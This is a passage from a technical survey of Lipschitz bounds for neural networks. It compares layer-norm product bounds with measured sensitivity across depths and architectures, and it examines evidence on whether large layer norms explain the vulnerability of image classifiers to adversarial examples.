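The adversarial test is weaker than it looks because the attack is designed to increase the classification error and may miss steeper points that do not increase it. None of the tests can rule out a narrow, very steep region far from the data. Such a region would raise the global Lipschitz constant but would not affect the network's outputs on ordinary images or slightly changed versions of them.

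Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower estimate is the better guide to that behaviour. Their two-input classifier suggests why. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points, so the largest slope at those points was almost the maximum.

They also added the largest Jacobian norm to the training loss of a network with one hidden layer. This penalty changed the network's behaviour enough to improve performance on test data, but it hardly changed the product bound.

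In shallower networks, the product bound can rise and fall with the measured sensitivity even when its value is too large. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, training multiplied the product bound by 66 and the largest Jacobian norm by 63. With 65,536 hidden units, the factors were 10 and 40, so the ratio of the bound to the norm fell by three quarters. In five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width, the product bound, the largest Jacobian norm and the test error all rose until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell. Product bounds can therefore be useful for comparing networks of the same shallow design, but in ResNet50 the product bound grew far faster than the measured sensitivity.

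### Transformers and graph networks

For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could measure only the lower estimate, because standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A finite upper bound requires restrictions on the inputs or the architecture. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) restricts the inputs to a local region and derives a bound that depends on how a self-attention block distributes its attention.

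*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer by limiting the size of the inputs to attention. Its attention operation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when every input has unit norm. The paper measures a change by its largest root-mean-square size at any position in the text, so its bounds are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

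Individual components of a transformer can come very close to their bounds. Self-attention uses softmax to turn scores into positive weights that sum to 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is at most ½ in every ℓₚ norm, including the Euclidean norm. The largest values measured on attention scores were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, with both models answering questions from a standard test. On the output scores of ResNet50, the measured values stayed well below ½. Even when the bound for one component is accurate, the product of the bounds can still be too large, because other components may be steep at different inputs or in different directions.

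Product-type bounds can be fairly tight for whole networks when the networks are shallow, because there are few places where the bound can lose accuracy. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) tested two-layer graph neural networks. Its bound multiplies one factor per layer, computed from the sizes of the layer's weights and filters. The bound was 1.0 to 2.0 times the measured Jacobian norm on the Cora dataset and 1.3 to 4.0 times on Chameleon.

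Each network's ratio in the table is an upper limit on the looseness factor, with the caveat that the ratios for AlexNet and GoogleNet don't count pooling layers. Ratios based on image pairs are probably much too high, as the two AlexNet rows from Zou and colleagues show.

| Network or component | Norm | Upper bound | Lower estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input classifier (Khromov and Singh) | Euclidean | 389.1 | 144.2, dense sampling | 2.7 |
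| Fully connected digit classifier (Bose) | Euclidean | 997.5 | 27.93, image pairs | 36 |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (Bose) | Euclidean | 727.1 | 19.28, image pairs | 38 |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers (Zou and colleagues) | Euclidean | 2,511 | 1.44, Jacobians at 500 images | 1,700 |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers (Zou and colleagues) | Euclidean | 2,511 | 0.00732, image pairs | 343,000 |
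| AlexNet, all layers (Scaman and Virmaux) | Euclidean | 3.62 × 10⁷ | none for these weights | unknown |
| GoogleNet, convolutional layers (Zou and colleagues) | Euclidean | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.0484, image pairs | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| ResNet50 (Khromov and Singh) | Euclidean | plotted only | plotted only, Jacobians at 200,000 images | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Two-layer graph networks (*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis*) | Euclidean | plotted only | plotted only, Jacobians | 1.0 to 4.0 |
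| Softmax on GPT-2 attention scores (*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*) | ℓₚ | 0.5 | 0.4999, small perturbations | 1.0002 |

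## Why the bound grows with depth faster than sensitivity

The deepest networks have the widest measured gaps, but they also differ from the others in size, data and training. Scaman and Virmaux came closer to isolating depth by training networks of four depths on the same task. In their first series, networks with 20 ReLUs in every hidden layer learned a smooth random function of two inputs from 15,000 sample points. In the second, convolutional networks learned to classify handwritten digits, and the deeper ones had extra copies of the same 64-channel convolution.

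| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found | Product bound ÷ slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5.0 |
| Two inputs | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| Two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 36 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 278 |
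| Convolutional | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁵ | 107.8 | 42,000 |

As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers in the two-input series, the steepest slope grew 2.6-fold and the product bound 583-fold. These slopes come from a grid search, which is reliable with only two inputs, so the ratios in the last column are close to the true looseness factors.

The slopes for the convolutional networks come from simulated annealing, and Scaman and Virmaux thought they were probably too low. But the ratio of the bound to these slopes grew about 6,000-fold between 4 and 10 layers. Search error could explain all of that growth only if annealing underestimated the steepest slope by a factor about 6,000 times larger at 10 layers than at 4. In the two-input series, annealing's estimate was never more than a factor of 3 below the grid search's, although searching a whole image is much harder.

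Fazlyab and colleagues also plotted upper bounds for a 100-layer network, but they drew its weights at random from a normal distribution, so the plot is not evidence about trained networks.

### A constant factor per layer

Adding a layer multiplies the product bound by the layer's spectral norm, ‖W‖. It multiplies the network's sensitivity by a smaller number g, the factor by which the layer stretches the changes that reach it. The looseness factor is therefore multiplied by ‖W‖/g. If this ratio averages c, the looseness factor after K layers is about cᴷ. With c = 1.5, that is 58 after 10 layers and 640 million after 50. With c = 2, it is 1,024 after 10 layers and 10¹⁵ after 50.

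Scaman and Virmaux's networks fit this pattern. The looseness factors in the two-input series have geometric means of 1.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2 per round of ReLUs, in order of depth. The comparison with SeqLip gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't depend on a search for steep points. In the convolutional series, the product bound was 2.0 times SeqLip at 4 layers and 5.5 times at 10, which is a factor of 1.26 and 1.21 per round, respectively. The 10-layer network had a slightly smaller error per round but three times as many rounds.

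The same arithmetic makes the gap for ResNet50 less surprising, since forty orders of magnitude spread over 50 layers is a factor of about 6 per layer. This average is rough because residual blocks add terms as well as multiplying them.

### Random linear layers

Even with random weights, the product bound can outgrow average sensitivity by a factor of about 2 per layer. Suppose a network has no ReLUs and each layer is an n × n matrix W of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For a fixed vector x, each of the n entries of Wx has variance ‖x‖²/n, so the layer preserves the squared length of x on average. But the spectral norm of W approaches 2 as n grows, so the product bound for K layers approaches 2ᴷ.

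This network is really a single matrix, W_K⋯W₁, and its Lipschitz constant is that matrix's spectral norm. *Generating random density matrices* (2010) gives the distribution of the squared singular values of such a product for large n. Its upper edge is

(K + 1)^(K+1) / K^K,

and the square root of this number is the limiting spectral norm. With one layer it is √4 = 2, as it should be. With ten layers it is √(11¹¹/10¹⁰), or about 5.3.

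| Layers | Product of the norms | Norm of the product | Looseness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 | 192 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 7.46 | 1.4 × 10⁵ |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11.7 | 9.6 × 10¹³ |

For deep networks, the true norm grows roughly as √(2.7K), where K is the number of layers. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows that the norm's average growth per layer approaches a factor of 1, while the product bound doubles with each layer. These results assume that the layers are very wide compared with the number of layers.

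The reason is that the directions the two layers stretch most are not aligned. Because the layers are independent, the second layer leaves the length of the change that the first layer doubled about the same, as it would for any other fixed vector. A different change to the input grows slightly more over the two layers, by a factor of 2.6, but no change doubles in both.

Networks that people manage to train usually start out with this kind of stable sensitivity. Training sends gradients backwards through the same matrices, so if sensitivity doubled at every layer, the gradients would too. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, 2017) describes keeping the Jacobian's mean squared singular value near 1 as essential for preventing gradients from exploding or vanishing exponentially. A stricter condition, dynamical isometry, requires all the singular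 values to be near 1. Deep linear networks meet it if their starting matrices are orthogonal, which makes the product bound exact. With Gaussian matrices, the Jacobian's mean squared singular value can be near 1 while every layer's largest singular value is 2.

### ReLU layers at He initialization

ReLU networks need larger starting weights because the ReLUs remove part of every signal. He initialization, a standard choice, sets the variance of the weights to 2/n. This raises the spectral norm of a square layer to 2√2, or about 2.83, and the product bound for K such layers to (2√2)ᴷ. The bound is 32,768 for 10 layers and about 10⁹ for 20.

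The average effect on a small change is still neutral. Suppose the layer receives an input x and a small change v. Each entry of Wv has a mean square of 2‖v‖²/n, and a ReLU passes that entry on only if the matching entry of Wx is positive. Reversing the signs of all the weights in one row switches its unit on or off, but it does not alter the square of that row's entry in Wv. Both versions of the row are equally likely, so on average the ReLUs keep half of the squared change:

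n × ½ × 2‖v‖²/n = ‖v‖².

The mean squared gain along a fixed direction is therefore 1 for every layer with ReLUs, however many layers there are.

At a given input, the network does not stretch the worst direction much more than a typical one. About half of each layer's units are off, and deleting them leaves matrices about n/2 wide whose entries have variance 2/n. That variance is one over the new width, as in the linear network. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) justifies treating the units at a fixed input as coin flips that are independent of the weights. The first and last layers need a small adjustment because each loses units on only one side. With that adjustment, the Jacobian norm at a fixed input is about 10 for ten square layers, compared with the product bound of 32,768.

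### Proved bounds for random ReLU networks

A calculation at one input doesn't rule out the network being far steeper at another. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues studied the global Lipschitz constant in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (2023). Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and one output. The hidden layers use a version of He initialization, and the output weights have variance 1.

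With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is very likely to lie between two fixed multiples of √d, regardless of the width and the biases. If N is much larger than d, the first layer's norm is about √2 and the output layer's is about √N, so the product bound is already too large by a factor on the order of √(N/d).

For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved that the constant is very likely to be at least √d/4, provided that N is at least a fixed multiple of dL². Their upper bound is proportional to

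(3√2)^L √d √(ln(eN/(d + 1))).

The two bounds therefore diverge exponentially with depth. The proof holds the hidden layers fixed and treats the gradient as the random output weights applied to vectors that come out of those layers. Geuchen and colleagues bounded the length of those vectors by the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms, and this step introduces the exponential factor. They noted that an earlier result for very wide networks without biases had no such dependence on depth.

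Dirksen and colleagues removed the exponential factor by bounding the hidden layers as a whole. For wide enough networks without biases, they proved that the hidden layers together magnify any small change by at most a fixed constant, at every input and at any depth. The Lipschitz constant of the full network is then very likely to lie between two fixed multiples of

√(d(1 + ln L)).

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by 2.4. It multiplies the product bound by (2√2)⁹⁹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

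The logarithm comes from taking the maximum over all inputs. At any single input, the gradient's length is on the order of √d, regardless of depth. Nearby inputs differ in the on/off state of only a few ReLUs, so their gradients are similar, and checking a finite set of inputs is enough to approximate the maximum. That set has to become finer as the network gets deeper, and its size grows roughly as L to a power proportional to d. The maximum of that many normally distributed numbers is on the order of √(d ln L). The matching lower bound shows that the Lipschitz constant does grow at this rate.

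So in these random networks, the largest Jacobian norm is only slightly larger than the norm at a typical input. Computing the norm at a few inputs would give a good estimate of the global Lipschitz constant, while the product bound would be too loose to be useful.

If the network has biases drawn from suitable symmetric distributions, the result is less precise because the upper bound grows as √L instead of √(ln L) while the lower bound stays the same. The √d in all these results comes from the scaling of the first and last layers, and it disappears with the original He initialization.

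The width requirement is a bigger limitation. The two-sided result needs N to be at least a constant times dL⁶(1 + ln L). For ten hidden layers, that is more than three million units per layer for each input dimension, even if the constant is 1. The networks people use are far narrower, so the theorem does not cover them, though it supports the pattern in the calculations above.

### What training changes

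These results depend on each layer's weights being independent of the changes that reach it. Training breaks that independence because it adjusts all the layers together to fit the same data. A trained layer can then multiply the size of the changes that matter by any factor from 0 to its spectral norm. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

Khromov and Singh compared fully connected networks before and after training on MNIST1D. The networks had one to five hidden layers of 64 units. They fitted power laws to the results for networks with two or more hidden layers. The table shows the change between two and five hidden layers, calculated from those fits.

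| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | × 1.3 | × 21 |
| Largest Jacobian norm | × 0.10 | × 6.4 |
| Ratio of the two | × 13 | × 3.3 |

Before training, the deeper networks were much less sensitive than the shallower ones. PyTorch's default initialization would produce about this result. It gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n), so a ReLU layer has a mean squared gain of 1/6 and shrinks a typical change to about 0.41 of its length. Three extra layers would shrink it to about 0.07, and in the experiment they reduced the average Jacobian norm by about the same factor.

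After training, the deeper networks were more sensitive. A network that starts out almost flat has to become steeper to separate the classes, and the deeper networks had to steepen more. The ratio of the product bound to the measured sensitivity still grew with depth, but by much less than before training. Training therefore seems to have made the layers in these networks better aligned than random ones, which fits the earlier finding that the middle layers of a plain fully connected network can stay aligned. Networks with two to five hidden layers cover too small a range of depths to tell whether the growth is a power law or exponential.

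### How norms grow without a steeper function

During training, the product bound grew much faster in ResNet50 than in a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, although sensitivity, measured by the largest Jacobian norm, grew at almost the same rate in both. The bound grew as the epoch number to the power 7.32 in ResNet50 and 0.59 in the smaller network. For the largest Jacobian norm, the powers were 0.49 and 0.46.

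ResNet50's product bound grew faster even though its individual layer norms grew more slowly on average. If each of K norms grows as the epoch number to the power a, their product grows to the power Ka. Dividing each product's exponent by the number of layers gives about 0.15 per layer for ResNet50 and 0.30 for the smaller network, which has two layers of weights. The 19-fold rise in ResNet50's product bound between epochs 60 and 90 requires an average rise of only 6% in each layer's norm.

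The remaining question is why those small increases did not make the function steeper at the same rate. Part of the answer may be normalization. Batch normalization divides each channel of a layer's output by that channel's standard deviation, so doubling the weights before it has almost no effect on what comes out. The loss doesn't change either, which means that its gradient g has no component along the weight vector w. A plain gradient step of size η is therefore perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem

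‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Every such step increases the norm of the weights, whether or not it makes the function steeper. Weight decay counters this growth by shrinking the weights a little at each step.

Whether the growth shows up in the product bound depends on whether the norm of each layer is taken together with its normalization or separately. Suppose a layer has two channels with weights of 100 and 0.01, and each receives its own input with a standard deviation of 1. Normalization multiplies the first channel by 0.01 and the second by 100, so both inputs come out unchanged. Merging the two steps before taking the norm gives the correct value, 1. Taking the norms separately gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. Multiplying both weights by the same number would change neither result, but as the ratio between the weights grows, the product of the separate norms grows while the function stays the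 same. It is unclear from the ResNet50 totals how much of their growth came from this.

Normalization can also do the reverse and make a function steeper without raising any weight norm, as in Soleymani and colleagues' networks.

Without normalization, uneven rescaling of ReLU units can raise the bound, but plain gradient descent causes little of it. Because such rescaling does not change the loss, very small gradient steps change the squared lengths of a unit's incoming weights (including its bias) and outgoing weights by equal amounts, so their difference keeps its initial value. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, does not preserve this difference. That may be why Kuang and colleagues found that rescaling recovered nearly all of the semidefinite methods' advantage on networks trained with an adaptive optimizer.

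In Khromov and Singh's experiments, Adam also raised both the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm far more than ordinary gradient descent did, even when the networks were compared at the end of training. Khromov and Singh suggest this is because Adam moves the weights further from their starting values.

Norms can also grow because training scales up the network's scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss, so training keeps increasing the weights. This makes the function steeper but doesn't change the certified radii. Scaling can't be the only cause of growth, because Khromov and Singh saw similar increases with a squared-error loss, which penalizes scores that are too large.

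### Comparing networks of different depths

A product bound depends on the typical size of the layer norms and the number of layers, K. The K-th root of the bound is the geometric mean of the norms, which measures their typical size separately from depth. In Scaman and Virmaux's two-input series, this mean was 2.4, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.7, in order of depth. The 5-layer and 10-layer networks had almost identical means, 2.67 and 2.68, but their product bounds were 134 and 19,248.

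In the convolutional series, the mean spectral norm grew from 3.6 at 4 layers to 4.6 at 10. If the mean had stayed at its 4-layer value, the product bound would still have risen about 2,300-fold. The larger norms account for the remaining factor of 11.

A less sensitive network can even have the larger product. In the two-input series, the product more than doubled between 5 and 7 layers, while the steepest slope fell from 7.1 to 6.5. When networks differ in depth, the difference between their product bounds mostly reflects the number of layers. The geometric mean of the norms is easier to compare across depths, but it does not bound the Lipschitz constant, and two networks with the same mean can have very different sensitivities.

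## Whether large layer norms explain adversarial vulnerability

Networks of the same depth can have very different layer norms, and many researchers have believed that those with larger norms are easier to attack. Liang and Huang spelled out the argument behind this belief. Large layer norms imply a large global Lipschitz constant, which implies that the network is steep near the data, which implies that attacks can change its predictions. Each step has counterexamples. The argument may still hold often enough in trained networks to make large layer norms a useful warning, but experiments have given conflicting results.

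### Large norms in a flat network

Liang and Huang's Proposition 1 states that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. The proof uses diagonal weight matrices, such as

W₁ = diag(1000, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1000).

W₁ zeroes the second coordinate and W₂ zeroes the first, so the output is zero for every input, although the product bound is a million.

This example is weak evidence about trained networks because a network with a constant output is useless as a classifier. Kuang and colleagues' rescaling theorem is more relevant because it allows the product bound of an accurate classifier to grow without limit while every score stays the same.

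Small layer norms don't guarantee a stable network either if it contains normalization layers. Soleymani and colleagues proved this for batch normalization with orthogonal weight matrices, then used the proof to predict which changes to an image would hurt trained networks. Many images, written as matrices of pixels, are roughly low-rank, meaning a few row and column patterns account for most of the picture. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, independent noise in every pixel, which adds many new patterns, reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more than noise of the same size built from the image's own patterns. This matches the prediction, but the link to the theorem is loose because the theorem treats a whole batch as the input and the experiments used random noise, which is much weaker than a deliberate attack.

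### A steep function that is flat near the data

A classifier can be very steep in places where there is no data. Suppose one class consists of inputs between 0 and 0.4 and the other of inputs between 0.6 and 1, and the classifier picks the upper class when its output exceeds 0.5. The function

f(x) = 50 ReLU(x − 0.49) − 50 ReLU(x − 0.51)

is 0 up to x = 0.49, rises to 1 at x = 0.51 and stays there. Its global Lipschitz constant is 50, but an input has to move by at least 0.1 before its class changes, and no classifier could do better on these data. Squeezing the rise into a tenth of the width raises the constant to 500 without changing any prediction. A certificate based on the global constant would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001.

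Liang and Huang's Proposition 2 extends this to any number of dimensions. They assume that images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the size of the attack, so balls of radius ε around images of different classes don't touch. A network can therefore approximate the function that gives the correct label throughout every ball, and so classify every attacked image correctly. To make the Lipschitz constant large, they add two boxes of inputs outside the range of the data, with a narrow gap between them, and require the outputs on the two boxes to differ by at least 1. As the gap narrows, the slope across it grows without limit, while the outputs near the images stay correct.

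The assumption about separation is realistic for common image sets. Liang and Huang cite Yang and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the classes in CIFAR-10 are much further apart than the usual attack sizes require. But the proposition shows only that robust networks with huge constants exist, and training might never produce one. Khromov and Singh's two-input classifier was steepest near the class boundaries, close to the training points, so its global constant was a good estimate of its slope near the data.

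Any accurate classifier must have some steepness. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart and each has a margin of m, the difference between the two class scores must change by at least 2m between the images, so the Lipschitz constant is at least √2 m/d. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* also describes a conjecture that a network which fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training points.

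### Norms mean little without margins

Even where a network's scores change steeply near an image, a perturbation changes the prediction only if it closes the gap between the top two scores. For example, a classifier with the scores 1000x and 1000x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of about 1,414, but it picks the second class for every x.

To explain adversarial vulnerability, the slope also has to be large compared with the margin. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes the product bound and every margin 10 times larger, but doesn't change any of the network's decisions.

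Rescaling can also make every layer norm small. In a ReLU network without normalization layers, dividing each weight matrix by its own spectral norm, and each layer's biases by the product of the norms up to and including that layer, shrinks all the scores by a factor equal to the product bound. Their order is unchanged. Rescaling can therefore give any such classifier, however fragile, layers of spectral norm 1 without changing its decisions. If the original has five layers of norm 10, a margin of 10 becomes 0.0001.

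Comparing two networks by their norms alone can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose one has a product bound of 20 and a typical margin of 0.5, and the other has a bound of 200 and a typical margin of 20. The network with the larger bound has a certified radius of 0.071, four times the other's 0.018.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar observation by Béthune and colleagues that dividing the scores of any L-Lipschitz classifier by L makes it 1-Lipschitz. This weakens Liang and Huang's warning that limiting the global constant limits what a network can represent. They note that no 1-Lipschitz function can closely fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope is as steep as −4. That matters when the output values have to be right, but a classifier only needs the right score to be the highest. Limiting the constant still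 affects training, because the usual loss is lower when margins are large and the network can no longer get large margins simply by scaling up its scores.

### A vulnerable classifier with a single layer

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the argument from layer norms, also reported evidence that vulnerability doesn't require many layers. They attacked several classifiers of handwritten digits and recorded the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 gives the Euclidean length of the distortion.

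| Classifier | Weight decay | Test error | Average distortion | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| One layer of 400 pretrained features | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

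A linear classifier has a single weight matrix, so its product bound has one factor and is exact. The linear classifier trained with the weakest weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers. A digit classifier can therefore be this vulnerable without any compounding across layers.

High dimension is enough to explain why the linear classifier resists random noise but not an attack. The most damaging change points along the difference between two classes' weight vectors. A random change of the same length typically moves the gap between their scores about 28 times less, because only a small part of it lies along that direction.

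Stronger weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier. Smaller norms alone don't explain this gain, because dividing all the classifier's weights and biases by the same number would not have changed the distortion needed. The gain must have come from changes in their relative values. The stronger weight decay also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

The comparison slightly favours the deeper networks, since the attack finds the shortest change exactly for a linear classifier but only approximately for a network with hidden layers. The table also doesn't rule out that compounding makes some much deeper networks more vulnerable. AlexNet's average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, about a tenth of the linear classifier's. But an AlexNet input has about 155,000 values, so if both figures use the same measure, the Euclidean length is about 2.6, longer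 than the linear classifier's 1.7. The two attacks are not closely comparable, because the images differ and the AlexNet attack tried to get every image classified as an ostrich. Still, AlexNet's adversarial changes were not unusually short, despite its product bound of 792,792.

### Shrinking the norms of CIFAR-10 networks

If large layer norms caused vulnerability, shrinking them during training should help. Liang and Huang tested this on CIFAR-10 with four image classifiers: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. They used three kinds of regularizer:

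- **Weight decay**, which shrinks all the weights.
- **Singular value clipping**, which caps each layer's spectral norm directly.
- **Norm decay**, their own method, which adds a multiple of the average layer norm to the training loss. It uses either the ℓ₁ norm, the largest sum of absolute values in any column of the layer's matrix, or the ℓ∞ norm, the largest such sum in any row.

They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, or one grey level. They chose such a small change because at four grey levels every network's accuracy was close to zero. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network still classified correctly under attack.

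| Network | No regularizer | ℓ∞ norm decay at 0.01 | Spectral norms clipped at 0.5 | Best of 16 regularized settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.9 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.2 | 27.7 | 34.3 |

In the main results, the strongest setting of every regularizer lowered the robust accuracy of all four networks. ResNet-18 lost almost half of its robust accuracy under the strongest ℓ∞ norm decay, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 93.2% to 93.0%.

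Weaker settings sometimes helped. Of the 64 combinations of network and regularizer setting, 22 gave higher robust accuracy than training without one. Most of these gains were small, and the tables give one figure per setting with no measure of variation between training runs, so some may be due to chance.

The appendix results make the pattern less clear. Clipping ResNet-18's spectral norms at 0.1, much tighter than any setting in the main results, gave its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%. Making ℓ∞ norm decay ten times stronger raised robust accuracy from 20.0% to 25.8%. Shrinking the norms further had no consistent effect, so these experiments do not establish that large norms protect a network.

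Liang and Huang suggest that a norm penalty makes the network less free to be flat near the data, so training sacrifices flatness to keep the network accurate. They did not test this by measuring slopes near the data. They also read the earlier Parseval results less favourably than Cisse and colleagues did, noting that the method improved robustness only slightly in most cases and reduced it in some.

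### Robust networks with large norms

Adversarial training is a more direct test because it produces networks that are much harder to attack. Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three versions of adversarial training and compared the layers' ℓ∞ norms with those of ordinarily trained networks. The robust networks had similar or larger norms, and the difference was especially clear for SENet-18.

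This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need small ℓ∞ layer norms to be robust, but weaker evidence about the product bound, which uses spectral norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the natural choice for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and it is very quick to compute for convolutions. But for a matrix with m rows and n columns, the spectral norm can be anywhere from 1/√n to √m times the ℓ∞ norm. A convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows and columns, so its spectral norm could be up to 256 times larger or smaller than its ℓ∞ norm. In practice the two may rise and fall together. When singular value clipping held the spectral norms fixed, the ℓ₁ norms stayed almost constant, which Liang and Huang took as a sign of strong correlation. They did not compare the spectral norms or margins of robust and ordinary networks.

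### How batch normalization offsets smaller weights

Batch normalization cancels changes in the overall size of the weights before it, so a penalty on the convolutional weights can shrink their norms without making the network less sensitive. The normalization layer's own norm grows to compensate.

Liang and Huang saw signs of this in their own networks, where the norms of the batch normalization layers sometimes exploded as those of the convolutional layers fell. They repeated the norm-decay experiments while capping the batch normalization norms at 5. With the cap, ResNet-18's robust accuracy under ℓ∞ norm decay at 0.01 rose from 20.0% to 27.8%, still well below the 37.0% it had without a regularizer. VGG-11 reached 64.9% in its best setting, compared with 60.2% without a regularizer. With ℓ₁ norm decay at 0.01, ResNet-18 classified only 10.4% of unaltered images correctly, close to the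 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

They concluded that regularizing norms is ineffective. But capping each batch normalization layer's norm at 5 still allows ten such layers to multiply the bound by almost ten million. The bounds could therefore have stayed too large to guarantee anything, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole network's bound is small.

In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), clipping the spectral norms of convolutional layers made image classifiers more accurate and somewhat harder to attack, but robustness improved less than expected. Some of the clipped convolutions still had large spectral norms when combined with the batch normalization layers that followed them. One of the architectures also adds the outputs of pairs of layers, so even if each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the sum can have a constant of 2.

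Batch normalization also complicates the comparison with adversarially trained networks, because a robust network can have larger weight norms without being steeper.

### Smaller bounds and more robust networks

In small networks without normalization, more robust classifiers have had smaller Lipschitz bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues compared ordinary training of digit classifiers with two robust methods, one that trains on adversarial examples and one that uses linear programming to limit the loss any attack could cause. The classifiers all had one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, and both robust methods produced lower LipSDP bounds than ordinary training. In a separate series of networks with 50 hidden units, training against larger attacks lowered both the bound and the accuracy.

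LipSDP bounds the global constant much more closely than the product of the spectral norms does, so this result connects robustness to the global constant but does not show that the layer norms fell. The researchers trained for robustness and the bound fell as a result, which leaves open whether lowering the bound would make a network robust. Fazlyab and colleagues write that a lower constant guarantees more robustness around each input, but by the certificate formula this holds only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor than the constant does. A network that gave almost the same scores to every image would have a tiny constant but be useless as a classifier.

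Newhouse and colleagues constrained the layer norms directly. They trained two three-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, without normalization or biases. Their product bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8, but both networks classified about 45% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked 2,000 test images with changes of increasing Euclidean length. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the changes grew. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but fell slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply.

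These bounds use a rescaled norm, which compares root-mean-square sizes instead of Euclidean lengths. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, converting to the ordinary spectral norm divides the whole product by √(3072/10), or 17.5, which gives Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. An image with a margin of 1 has a certified radius of 0.81 under the smaller bound and 0.0016 under the larger one.

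The first network also has smaller margins, as its lower probabilities suggest, so the 500-fold difference in the bounds does not imply a 500-fold difference in robustness. But the gain in robustness is real, because accuracy under attack does not depend on the scale of the scores.

The cause of the difference in robustness is less certain. The more robust network used the Muon optimizer and a method that limits large singular values, while the other used the AdamW optimizer and weight decay. Either the optimizer or the limit on the norms could have contributed, and the detailed comparison covers only one pair of networks. Both networks were also far less accurate than those in Liang and Huang's experiments, most of which classified more than 90% of unaltered images correctly.

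### What adversarial training makes small

Adversarial training can reduce a network's sensitivity near the data without reducing its layer norms. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* by comparing a common attack with power iteration.

The attack starts with a small random change to an image. It passes the changed image through the network and records how the scores move. It then multiplies that movement by the transpose of the Jacobian to get a new change that moves the scores further. It rescales this change to the allowed length and repeats the process. This is power iteration on the Jacobian, so the attack finds the direction the network stretches most at that image.

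Their theorem makes this exact under three conditions. No ReLU may switch on or off within the attack's range, the attack must try to move the scores as far as possible, and each new direction must completely replace the previous one. For attacks limited by Euclidean length ε, training then minimizes the average of

(ordinary loss) + λε‖J(x)‖

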